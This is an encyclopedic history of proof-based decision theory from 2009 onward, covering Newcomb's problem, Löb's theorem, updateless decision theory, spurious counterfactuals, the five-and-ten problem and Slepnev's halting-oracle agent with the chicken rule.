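# Proof-based decision theory: its history on online forums, from 2009 to 2026

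## Decision problems, source code and Löb's theorem

Proof-based decision theory studies agents that choose what to do by searching for formal proofs that a given action leads to a given result. From 2009 onwards, amateurs and the staff of a small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the subject mostly outside universities, on a private mailing list, on the discussion site LessWrong, at workshops and on a forum of their own. They wanted to know what it would mean for an artificial agent to decide well, and they proved a fair number of theorems. Then the work slowed, and people disagree about why. The disagreement has some wider interest because much research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) also proceeds without agreed methods. To follow this history, readers need to know two old puzzles about choice and one theorem of logic.

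### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, a player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record guessed what the player would choose. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The player knows all this.

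| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. The opaque box is already full or empty, so the player's choice can't change the probability q that it contains the million. Taking the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000q dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, whatever q is.

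Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for. Instead of a fixed q, it uses the probability of the million given the act, so taking one box gives the player good news about the contents. The textbook chapter *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected payoffs for a predictor who is right 95% of the time. Taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has an expected payoff of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, as it does whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

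Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it. One-boxers point out that people who take one box get rich. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by buying the ticket. They add that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever it held. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, some defenders of CDT concede that before the prediction it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational. That position is odd but workable for a person. It is harder to hold for a programmer whose agent will face a predictor that reads code, because the agent's disposition is its code, and the same code later makes the choice.

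The prisoner's dilemma raises the same issue with two players, who each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players are identical deterministic programs, each with the information that the other is identical. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) set out the causal calculation in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. Since neither program can influence the other, CDT holds p fixed, values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and recommends defection. EDT recommends cooperation because if one program cooperates, its copy is certain to do the same, and each gets 2 instead of the 1 they would get if both defected. Here too, EDT's recommendation doesn't require perfect copying. Against an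 opponent who matches the player's move 90% of the time, EDT assigns an expected value of 1.8 to cooperating and 1.2 to defecting.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a reason to look for an alternative to EDT, using a case called Evidential Blackmail. A program that trades shares faces a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher can predict the program perfectly from its source code, and has found out whether the scandal is real. The researcher writes to ask for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The letter explains this rule. Once the letter arrives, paying is a sign of no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing is a sign of a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so EDT recommends paying. But paying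 has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and the program gets the letter when there is no scandal only because it would pay. On average, a program that would pay loses $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

### An agent that is a program

Decision theory usually places the agent outside its problem. A function f maps actions to results, and the agent picks the action a for which f(a) is highest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to playing a video game, where the player presses buttons and the screen responds. An agent that is part of its world has only the world, not such a function, and its own choice is a fact about that world.

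The simplest version of the difficulty has no randomness and no hidden information. The agent is a deterministic program, A(). The world is another deterministic program, U(), which runs A() and returns the agent's payoff as a number. In the twin dilemma, U() runs A() twice and looks up the payoff for that pair of moves. The agent has the complete source code of both programs. Since A() always returns the same action and U() always returns the same number, the question of what would happen if the agent acted differently has no answer until someone defines what it means.

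Neither standard theory supplies one. EDT needs the probability of a result given an action, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent can work out from its own code that it won't take the action, the fraction is 0/0. Adding a little artificial uncertainty makes the division possible but can lead EDT to recommend bad actions. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action, and takes the better one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. If it takes the better action, it has probably been damaged, so EDT rates that action very poorly.

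To evaluate an action, CDT takes a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows leading into the node for the agent's action, and sets that node to the action being considered. However, an accurate description of a computer contains transistors and no node labelled "action". Even if someone adds a suitable node, setting it does not affect the copy in the other room, so CDT evaluates a situation in which one program returns "cooperate" and an identical program with identical input returns "defect". Soares and Fallenstein object that this ignores a logical connection between the two programs, which makes that combination impossible whatever the causal graph looks like.

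A natural repair is to vary the output of the algorithm itself, so that every copy changes together, which is the idea behind updateless decision theory (UDT). This gives the right-looking answer in the twin dilemma, at a price. The agent must now suppose that a fixed piece of mathematics comes out differently from how it does come out. Take a program whose entire code is "return defect". In classical logic "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so it is true that if this program cooperates, it gets 2. It is equally true that if this program cooperates, it gets a million. Both statements have short proofs, and neither is any help in judging whether "defect" was a good thing to write. (Provable but empty statements of this kind about an agent's own actions later got the name "spurious counterfactuals".)

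The agent needs a *logical counterfactual*, a claim about what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give. People seem able to reason this way. Soares and Fallenstein's example is the question of whether P equals NP, roughly whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It sounds right to say that if P equalled NP, much of the internet's encryption would fail, and it would still sound right to someone who had a proof that P does not equal NP. But formal logic would give that person no grounds for preferring the statement to its opposite, because everything follows from a contradiction. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating logical counterfactuals that decision theory could use, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open in 2019.

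Proof search avoids part of this problem. Before choosing an action, an agent can read the code of U() and prove "if A() returns *cooperate*, then U() returns 2" without predicting what A() will return. Nobody has to find and label the agent's copies in the world, because the proof covers every place where U() depends on A(). So one might define "would lead to" as "provably implies". Whether that is a good definition depends on what a proof system can prove about the agent using it, and some of the results are surprising.

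### Peano arithmetic and self-reference

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, both precise enough for a machine to check. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A program can therefore search for proofs by checking every string of symbols, starting with the shortest. The usual system in this subject is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction scheme, by which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n.

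A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters a great deal to an agent that acts on proofs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes, an inconsistent system proves every statement. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove false statements. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound.

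PA is about numbers, but if we give every string of symbols a code number, "n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" becomes a relation between numbers, and PA can prove or disprove each instance of it. "Some number codes a proof of X" is then a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians write □X and read as "X is provable". The modal logic GL treats □ as a basic symbol with its own rules, and *A primer on provability logic* explains how GL applies to agents that read one another's source code. Programs also have code numbers, so "A() returns *cooperate*" is a sentence of arithmetic. If A() does return *cooperate*, PA has a proof of this sentence that traces the computation step by step.

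A text cannot contain a complete quotation of itself plus anything else, so self-reference needs another method. *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) describes the solution as a self-replicating recipe: the sentence contains instructions for producing the whole sentence, including the instructions. Programmers call a program built this way a quine. The same technique lets A() and U() refer to each other's source code without infinite regress.

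In arithmetic, let s(n) be the code of the sentence produced by replacing the variable x with the number n in the formula with code n. For any property C that PA can express, the formula "s(x) has property C" has some code d. Replacing x with d in this formula gives a sentence B, which states that s(d) has property C. By construction, s(d) is the code of B, so PA proves that B is true if and only if B's code has property C. This result is called the *diagonal lemma*.

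### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if P is provable, then P". It runs:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof uses three facts about provability, in which X and Y can be any sentences.

- **D1.** If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- **D2.** PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- **D3.** PA proves □X → □□X.

D1 holds because PA can check any actual proof. D2 holds because a proof of "if X, then Y" followed by a proof of X becomes a proof of Y when Y is added as the last line. D3 is the argument for D1 carried out inside PA. The logic chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the full version at about a dozen tedious pages and assumes the result without proving it.

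The other ingredient is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists. It resembles the paradoxical sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose that sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox and leaves a valid argument that needs one extra premise.

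That premise is the assumption of the theorem, that PA proves □P → P. Every line below is something PA proves.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → P), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, by assumption.
9. □ψ → P, from lines 7 and 8.
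10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

The first seven lines hold for any P, true or false. They show that any proof of ψ could be turned into a proof of P. The assumption is used only at line 8, to get from "P is provable" to P. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1, so ψ follows. ψ is therefore provable, and P then follows from line 9.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows why this is strange. Someone with no opinion on the conjecture will still say, "If there's a proof of it, then it's true", since saying so commits them to nothing about even numbers. But by Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", PA also proves Goldbach's conjecture. Likewise, if PA proved "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would also prove 1 + 2 = 5.

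Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0". Then □P → P amounts to "PA does not prove a contradiction", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the contradiction. So PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore gives a system that is consistent but not sound.

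The theorem matters for agents because it can also be used to get proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced an introduction to the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, includes his short explanation that it shows the kind of self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". A very small example is a program that searches through all the proofs of PA for a proof of the sentence P, "this program returns 1". It returns 1 if it finds a proof and otherwise searches forever.

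The program returns 1, though this isn't obvious from its code. Either outcome looks coherent: if a proof of P, the sentence saying that the program returns 1, exists, the program finds it and makes P true; if none exists, the program never stops and P is false. But PA can establish from the code that if P is provable, the program will find a proof and return 1, which is □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the program eventually finds a proof and returns 1. An agent that acts on proofs about its own actions is in much the same position, and the sentence that becomes true because the agent finds a proof of it need not be one its designer would have wanted.

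## 2009 to mid-2011: updateless decision theory and the first proof-searching agents

### From parallel universes to LessWrong

The first agents that acted on proofs about themselves grew out of a discussion of parallel universes. In January 1998 Wei Dai, a cryptographer, started a mailing list called everything-list for people interested in the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. If they do, many of them contain someone with exactly your memories and surroundings, and it's hard to say which of these people you are or whose fortunes your choice affects. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai was posting about probability and decision theory by that March. In a message titled *decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002), Dai recommended an article by the economist Barton Lipman on agents who do not know every logical implication of what they know, a difficulty that Dai's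 own theory later ran into.

According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, in March 2006 Dai sent the list a sketch that he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT". In May 2006 Gary Drescher published *Good and Real*, which argues that people in a deterministic universe still make real choices, and that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is rational even though it does not cause the box to contain the million.

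Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, and it soon became the main place for these discussions. On 19 March Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle there called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. After one result, it asks the player for $100. After the other, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 if asked. A player who is asked for the $100 gains nothing by paying, because the coin has already landed, but would have chosen to pay if they could have fixed a policy before the toss.

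### Wei Dai's rule

Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on 13 August of that year. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, and people now call this version UDT1. Dai's question is what an algorithm S should return, given an input X that contains all its memories and sense data. S comes with a list of programs it cares about, which stand for the universes it might be in. It also has a utility function U, which scores every combination of ways those programs might run. For each possible output Y, S forms a probability distribution P_Y over these combinations, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility:

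> Y* = the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

Here E is one complete record of how all the programs run, and P_Y(E) is the probability of that record if S returns Y on input X.

Dai applied the rule to counterfactual mugging, with an agent that starts with $100 and a coin that leads Omega to ask for the money on heads. With a perfect predictor the final balances are:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
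|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that first updated on seeing heads would look only at the heads column and refuse to pay. UDT1 leaves both columns at half weight, because its output on seeing heads also determines what Omega predicts in the tails case, and so it pays. Omega doesn't need to predict perfectly. With these amounts, paying is better whenever it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

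The agent still takes evidence into account. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must give the probability that the next ball will be red. Its answer after a certain sequence of draws only matters in runs that begin with that sequence, so the best answer is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, the same as with ordinary updating.

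In February 2010 Dai published a correction, UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy (a mapping from every possible input to an output) instead of one output at a time. Suppose, for example, that one copy of an agent sees the number 1 and another sees 2. They cannot communicate, and they win a prize only if one picks A and the other picks B. Under UDT1, the copy that sees 1 has to work out what the agent does on seeing 2, which in turn depends on what the agent does on seeing 1, so nothing guarantees that the two copies will choose differently. Under UDT1.1, both copies search the same list of policies and settle on the same one, perhaps "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2", and each carries out its part.

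Neither version explains where P_Y comes from. In counterfactual mugging, the agent needs the probability that Omega's prediction program returns "pay" *if* S returns "pay" on heads. But S is a fixed program, so finding this probability for any output S doesn't actually return is again the problem of logical counterfactuals. Dai assigned this job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He said that handling uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem, and assumed for the time being that the agent had such a subroutine.

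### Cooperation by proof

In the summer of 2010, Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on LessWrong as cousin_it, supplied a version of the hard part that used proofs in place of intuitions. His *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) poses two puzzles. The easier one uses the program described earlier, which looks for a proof that it returns 1. In this version, the proof can be no longer than some enormous limit, and the program returns 0 if the search fails. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, it returns 1.

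The harder puzzle has two programs, A and B, that can read each other's code. A returns 1 ("cooperate") if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, and 0 ("defect") otherwise. B does the same. Let P be the statement that they return the same value, and suppose for simplicity that both search for proofs in PA. If P has a short enough proof, both programs find it and return 1, so P is true. This argument can be carried out in PA from the programs' code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and the two programs cooperate.

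Yudkowsky had informally described the strategy of cooperating if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Before Slepnev's programs, people on LessWrong could only make it work between programs that recognised each other as identical. Slepnev's programs could be quite different, with their own length limits and possibly their own proof systems.

Against a simpler program that always defects, A defects too. If it cooperated, it would have found a proof that the two moves matched, which would be false. Against a program that always cooperates, "A and B return the same value" is equivalent to "A returns 1", which is the easier puzzle again. A therefore cooperates and scores 2 (in the payoffs used earlier), although it could have scored 3 by defecting. It misses the higher score because its code doesn't maximise anything and acts on one kind of proof, whatever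 the payoffs are.

Slepnev admitted to having studied the logic for only four days and asked readers to check the work. Much of the discussion concerned the difference between truth and provability. One reader argued that if both searches fail, both programs return 0, so their outputs match and A might as well be rewritten to return 1 in that case. Slepnev answered that matching outputs are not the same as a proof that they match, and that the rewritten program would cooperate with everybody. The discussion also covered Slepnev's argument that A defects against an opponent that always defects. The argument assumes that A's proof system is consistent, which people looking at the program from outside may assume but A can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

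### An agent that looks for the best provable result

On 12 August 2010 Slepnev published an agent that does try to maximise something. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) uses the earlier set-up, in which a world program U() calls an agent A(). The agent works as follows.

1. It goes through every proof up to a fixed maximum length.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "A()=a → U()=u", it records the pair (a, u).
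3. When the search is over, it finds the recorded pair with the largest u and returns the a from that pair.

If there are no such proofs at all, the agent needs some default, and Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both. U() calls A() once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and once to see what the agent takes. Two theorems follow quickly from the code of U(), without any need to examine A():

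- A()=1 → U()=1,000,000
- A()=2 → U()=1,000

The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

Slepnev called the reason this works "very weird". The agent returns 1, so "If A()=2, then U() is a billion" is true, like any conditional with a false premise. The agent doesn't find a proof of it, because if it did, it would take both boxes and return 2. U() would then be 1,000 instead of a billion, and PA would have proved something false. More generally, the agent always gets the largest u it finds in a theorem, since it makes that theorem's premise true by acting on it.

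The same reasoning shows that the agent can't prove in advance what it will decide, at least not with proofs well below the length limit. Suppose it proved that A() is not 2. One more step would give "A()=2 → U()=u" for any u, including a very large number. The agent would then return 2, contradicting the proof. As long as PA is consistent, the agent finds no such proof, and each action keeps one sensible-looking consequence. The "could" in Slepnev's title means roughly that the agent can't prove it won't take the action, even if a full trace of the program would prove it.

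One reader asked why the agent used proofs when it could substitute each action into U() in turn, run the result and pick the best. That would work equally well for the Newcomb program above, and Slepnev conceded that proof search adds little in such cases. Nesov devoted most of *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010), posted on 5 September, to answering the question. Suppose that instead of A(), the predictor calls A2(), a differently written program that always gives the same output. Replacing only the visible call to A() leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever A2() returns, just as CDT argues. An agent that searches for proofs can instead prove that A() and A2() give the same output, and conclude that the box is full if it takes only that one.

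Nesov concluded that nobody should give the agent a list of the places where its choice enters the world. U() is a constant program with no parameters, so its code fully determines its output, and the agent must discover for itself how that output depends on its choice. Nesov called this *ambient control*, because the agent acts on the world through any place where its decision can be inferred, and called the study of it *ambient decision theory* (ADT). Nesov's term for a proved statement that justifies an action is a *moral argument*. For Newcomb's problem, it is the conjunction of the two theorems above. The theorem about the action not taken is vacuous, but the one about the action taken isn't, and it is enough to determine the payoff. The agent values the output of the one actual program, and the alternatives appear only inside its proofs, so nobody has to specify how much imaginary worlds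 are worth.

Slepnev and Nesov gave nearly the same account of who deserved credit. Yudkowsky had suggested that a decision could control the world through more points than the agent's physical location. Dai had described a scheme in which the agent infers those points itself, leaving the inference to its intuition module. Nesov had the idea of ambient control, and Slepnev wrote the first explicit algorithm.

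The algorithm solved only part of the problem Dai had left open. P_Y was supposed to give probabilities, but the proof-searching agent can't evaluate an action if it can't prove an exact payoff. In the August thread, a commenter proposed letting the agent prove statements of the form "if X and A()=a, then U()=u", where X is an unproved assumption, and giving more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", from which everything follows, so the calculation would be useless.

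Slepnev claimed success only for what the thread called "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. (No agent can do well in every world, because a world can be written to inspect source code and punish one particular program.) Games with other players were a further obstacle. In a prisoner's dilemma between two maximising agents whose payoffs differ slightly, neither can treat the other as its copy. To prove "if I cooperate, I get 2", one agent must prove that the other will cooperate, which requires a proof that the other will *not* find a proof of some higher payoff from defecting. But a system that proves even one statement unprovable has in effect proved its own consistency, which PA can't do. Slepnev thought game theory "inherently harder than individual rationality" and doubted that any single maximising algorithm would settle it, since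 such an algorithm, playing against itself, would amount to a unique solution to every bargaining problem.

### Five and ten

The false premises do no harm in Slepnev's agent, but a small change in how the agent searches can make them very harmful. The standard illustration is a choice between $5 and $10, which ought to be an easy decision. In the informal version given in LessWrong's *5 and 10*, the agent reasons "I know that I'm a money-optimizer", so if it were to choose the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger sum, and therefore it should choose the $5.

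For a formal version, let A() return 5 or 10 and let U() return the same number, so that the agent gets whatever it takes. The agent follows a rule that sounds cautious: take the $10 unless there is a proof that taking the $5 is better. In detail, it searches through proofs up to a large limit for any statement of the form

> (A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)

with x greater than y. If it finds one, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

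Let T be the statement of this form with x = 5 and y = 0, meaning that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $0. T looks plainly false, but suppose it had a proof.

1. Suppose T is provable within the limit.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of T, or of another statement with x greater than y, and returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of T true.
4. Since A() is not 10, the second half of T has a false premise, and it is true as well.
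5. So if T is provable, T is true. The argument uses nothing but the code of A() and U(), so PA can carry it out, and PA proves □T → T.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.
7. The agent finds a proof, and takes the $5.

(Because the search has a limit, the argument strictly needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, which holds once the limit is large enough.)

PA's proof of T is valid. PA also proves that taking $10 yields $10, and the two results are compatible because the agent doesn't take the $10. T is a spurious counterfactual, true only because the agent believed it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* traces the fault to the hidden rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", even though a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it.

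Slepnev's agent of August 2010 escapes this trap. It collects all the proofs within its limit, rather than stopping at one that favours the $5, and acts on the largest payoff. "A()=10 → U()=10" has a very short proof, so the agent finds it and takes the $10. If it also found a proof that taking $10 yields nothing, PA would have proved a falsehood about an action the agent really takes. The five-and-ten failure therefore depends on which proofs an agent looks for and when it stops looking, and isn't inherent in proof search.

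Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein with being the first to point out that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) gave a fully worked example, after Nesov and another LessWrong user, orthonormal, had asked for one. The agent in the example receives a proof from a separate program, Q, instead of searching for one itself. It checks that the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, then takes that action. Q is designed to mislead the agent, and looks only for a proof that action 1, worth $5, is at least as good as the alternative, which is really worth $10. If there is such a proof, Q finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that there is such a proof, so the agent gets $5 less than it could have, even though it checked the proof. Nesov observed that Q differs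 from an ordinary proof searcher only in that it ignores the natural proofs and keeps searching until it finds the spurious one.

Slepnev went on to explain that this can happen without malice. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof that $10 is available must follow that computation, so it is long. The spurious proof can skip the computation because it doesn't need to cover what happens when the agent takes the $10. A designer who made the agent try short proofs first to save time might get the spurious proof without suspecting it.

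An obvious repair is to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that it can never prove that it won't take an action. Slepnev's objection was that all copies of the agent would have to share the same random source. If the predictor's copy and the real agent draw independently, an accidental deviation by one tells it nothing about the other, and the agent ends up with something like CDT. If they share a source, the designer has told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to find out for itself. (A repair that lasted longer, the chicken rule, has the agent take any action it can prove it won't take.)

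The August 2010 thread already contained a related warning about Dai's intuition module. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the module assigns high confidence to the claims that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5. The agent then takes action 2. This makes both claims true, the one about action 1 because its premise, that the agent takes action 1, is false, so training the module to avoid false statements would not help. Slepnev replied that "the truth vs provability distinction is actually the heart of decision theory". That seems right for this body of work. The August agent is safe because it acts on *every* short proof, and no similar guarantee covers a module that outputs only true statements.

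### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010, Drescher posed a different kind of problem, distilled from prisoner's dilemma cases that Dai and others had been discussing. Usually called "agent simulates predictor", or ASP, it is Newcomb's problem with the computing power reversed. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, while the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent and relies on general reasoning about how the agent decides.

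Slepnev later put this in terms of proofs. The agent is the one from August 2010, which searches for proofs up to a length limit M. The predictor also searches for proofs, up to a much smaller limit N, but it assumes as an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. If the predictor can prove what the agent will do, it fills the opaque box accordingly. The result follows in four steps.

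1. The agent has time to trace the whole run of the predictor, so it proves that the opaque box contains some definite sum X.
2. It therefore proves that taking one box yields X and that taking both yields X + 1,000.
3. A proof that one box yields something else as well would let the agent refute its own action, and the consistency of its system rules that out. So it takes both boxes.
4. The predictor doesn't need to know X to follow this argument, and the extra axiom covers the appeal to consistency. It proves that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

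The agent gets $1,000. The same algorithm gets $1,000,000 in the ordinary version of the problem, where it can't work out what the predictor will do. Extra computing power hurts the agent because once it has proved what X is, X no longer varies with the action it is considering, and the predictor can foresee this. Slepnev's explanation was that the existing formal versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". A person could presumably choose not to analyze the predictor, but the agent can't.

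Not everyone agreed that this was a defect. In the comments to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (Slepnev, 2010), Nesov argued that losing to the predictor in ASP shows nothing about the agent, because the predictor is in effect a rock, stipulated to predict two boxes and unaffected by what the agent decides. Drescher replied that it is only in UDT's sense of "depend" that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision. They were disputing whether that sense was the right one, so UDT's verdict couldn't settle the matter. Slepnev sided with Drescher, arguing that a human can win in this situation and UDT can't.

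Drescher had the stronger argument. Once the agent's algorithm is given, the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it does depend on the algorithm. A programmer deciding which algorithm to submit to such a predictor would have good reason to prefer a different one, and the whole project was about which algorithm to submit. Thirteen years later, Dai made much the same case in a reply to Nesov, arguing that the predictor, unlike a rock, reaches its answer by reasoning about UDT. Dai added that the natural remedy is an agent that does not update on logical facts or observations, but that nobody yet knew how to build one without creating other problems.

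ASP is one of five open problems that Slepnev listed in the same thread. The most similar of the others is the "stupid winner" problem, in which two players each write down an amount of money. If the amounts total $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligences can presumably get $5 each, but a human playing against a superintelligence can write down $9, confident that the superintelligence will foresee this and settle for $1. The other three problems were the prisoner's dilemma in a population where one player uses CDT and the rest use TDT, the general case of agents that read each other's code, and a choice where one action is clearly better although the exact payoff can't be computed. Dai later counted at least four of the five as still open.

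### The private mailing list

Drescher posted ASP not on LessWrong but to decision-theory-workshop, a private Google Groups mailing list where much of the work in this period took place. Public posts and comments show that at least Dai, Drescher, Nesov and Slepnev wrote to the list. Slepnev described its members as a small clique, and someone who followed the list said in 2011 that weeks or a month could go by without an email.

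Ideas from the list reached the public slowly and in pieces. Slepnev first described the August 2010 agent in an email to the list, then reposted the email as a LessWrong comment and expanded it into a post when two readers asked. ASP took longer to reach the public. Rice's timeline dates its publication to May 2011, when Slepnev posted it with Drescher's permission, though Slepnev had already stated it in a sentence or two in the comment thread of November 2010. Dai proposed a successor theory, UDT2, on the list in 2011, but the idea appeared in public only in a post by Slepnev in September 2013 and a comment by Dai in January 2014. The argument that a malicious proof searcher can mislead the agent also appeared on the list before it appeared on LessWrong.

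Some results left hardly any public trace. In November 2010 Slepnev reminded Nesov in passing that Dai's "existential" patch, apparently meant for cases where the payoff can't be computed, "has been shown to not work". A reader of that thread could not learn what the patch was or why it failed. Slepnev warned onlookers that the exchange referred to a great deal of earlier discussion on the list, and that they should read at their own risk. The list's members were satisfied that they had settled this question and the one about random actions, but anyone else working on the subject would have had to find the answers again.

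Slepnev seems to have seen this drawback. In the May 2011 post, he offered ASP as a sample of the list's work and asked whether LessWrong could produce the insights that such problems needed or whether the group should carry on by itself. One commenter favoured moving to LessWrong, with a separate section for decision theory, arguing that email threads were hard to follow and that a wider audience might bring in people able to help. The commenter expected the average standard of discussion to fall but the total number of good contributions to rise. The list later went dormant, as a commenter pointed out on *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*, a post about a new group for technical work on safe AI that would cover similar ground.

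## Late 2011 to 2012: the halting oracle and the chicken rule

The August 2010 agent only considered proofs up to a maximum length, a limit unrelated to the decision it faced. If the limit was too low, the agent would miss the proofs it needed, and nobody can work out the right limit by reading the world program. Removing the limit isn't enough, because an agent that searches forever has to act on something it finds along the way, and it may find a spurious proof first. In December 2011, Slepnev eliminated the limit in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), which describes an agent that is easier to analyze than the earlier one but can't be built.

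### The agent and the proof

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers, for any ordinary program, whether it will ever stop. No real program can do this. Slepnev's agent uses the oracle only to learn what a formal system S, such as PA, can prove. It asks whether a program that searches for a proof of X would ever stop, which happens only if X is provable. The agent A() is again part of a world program U() and has the source code of both. The agent takes three steps.

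1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such payoff, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it at once and makes the theorem false. A sound system has no false theorems, so if S is sound, it can't rule out any action this way, and the agent never carries out the threat. S therefore can't prove the empty conditionals that would follow from ruling out an action.

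In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking only the opaque box and action 2 is taking both. The proof that the agent takes action 1 needs two lemmas.

*Lemma 1. S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.* Both implications follow from the code of U() alone, as with the August 2010 agent.

*Lemma 2. If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.* Suppose S also proved A()=1 → U()=42. Since U() can't return both 42 and a million, S would prove A()≠1. Step 1 would then make the agent take an action that S had proved it wouldn't take, so S would have a false theorem, contrary to the assumption. The same argument covers action 2 and every other payoff.

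So step 1 never applies. In step 2 the agent finds that taking one box yields a million and taking two yields a thousand, and in step 3 it takes one box. The proof carries over easily to a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents.

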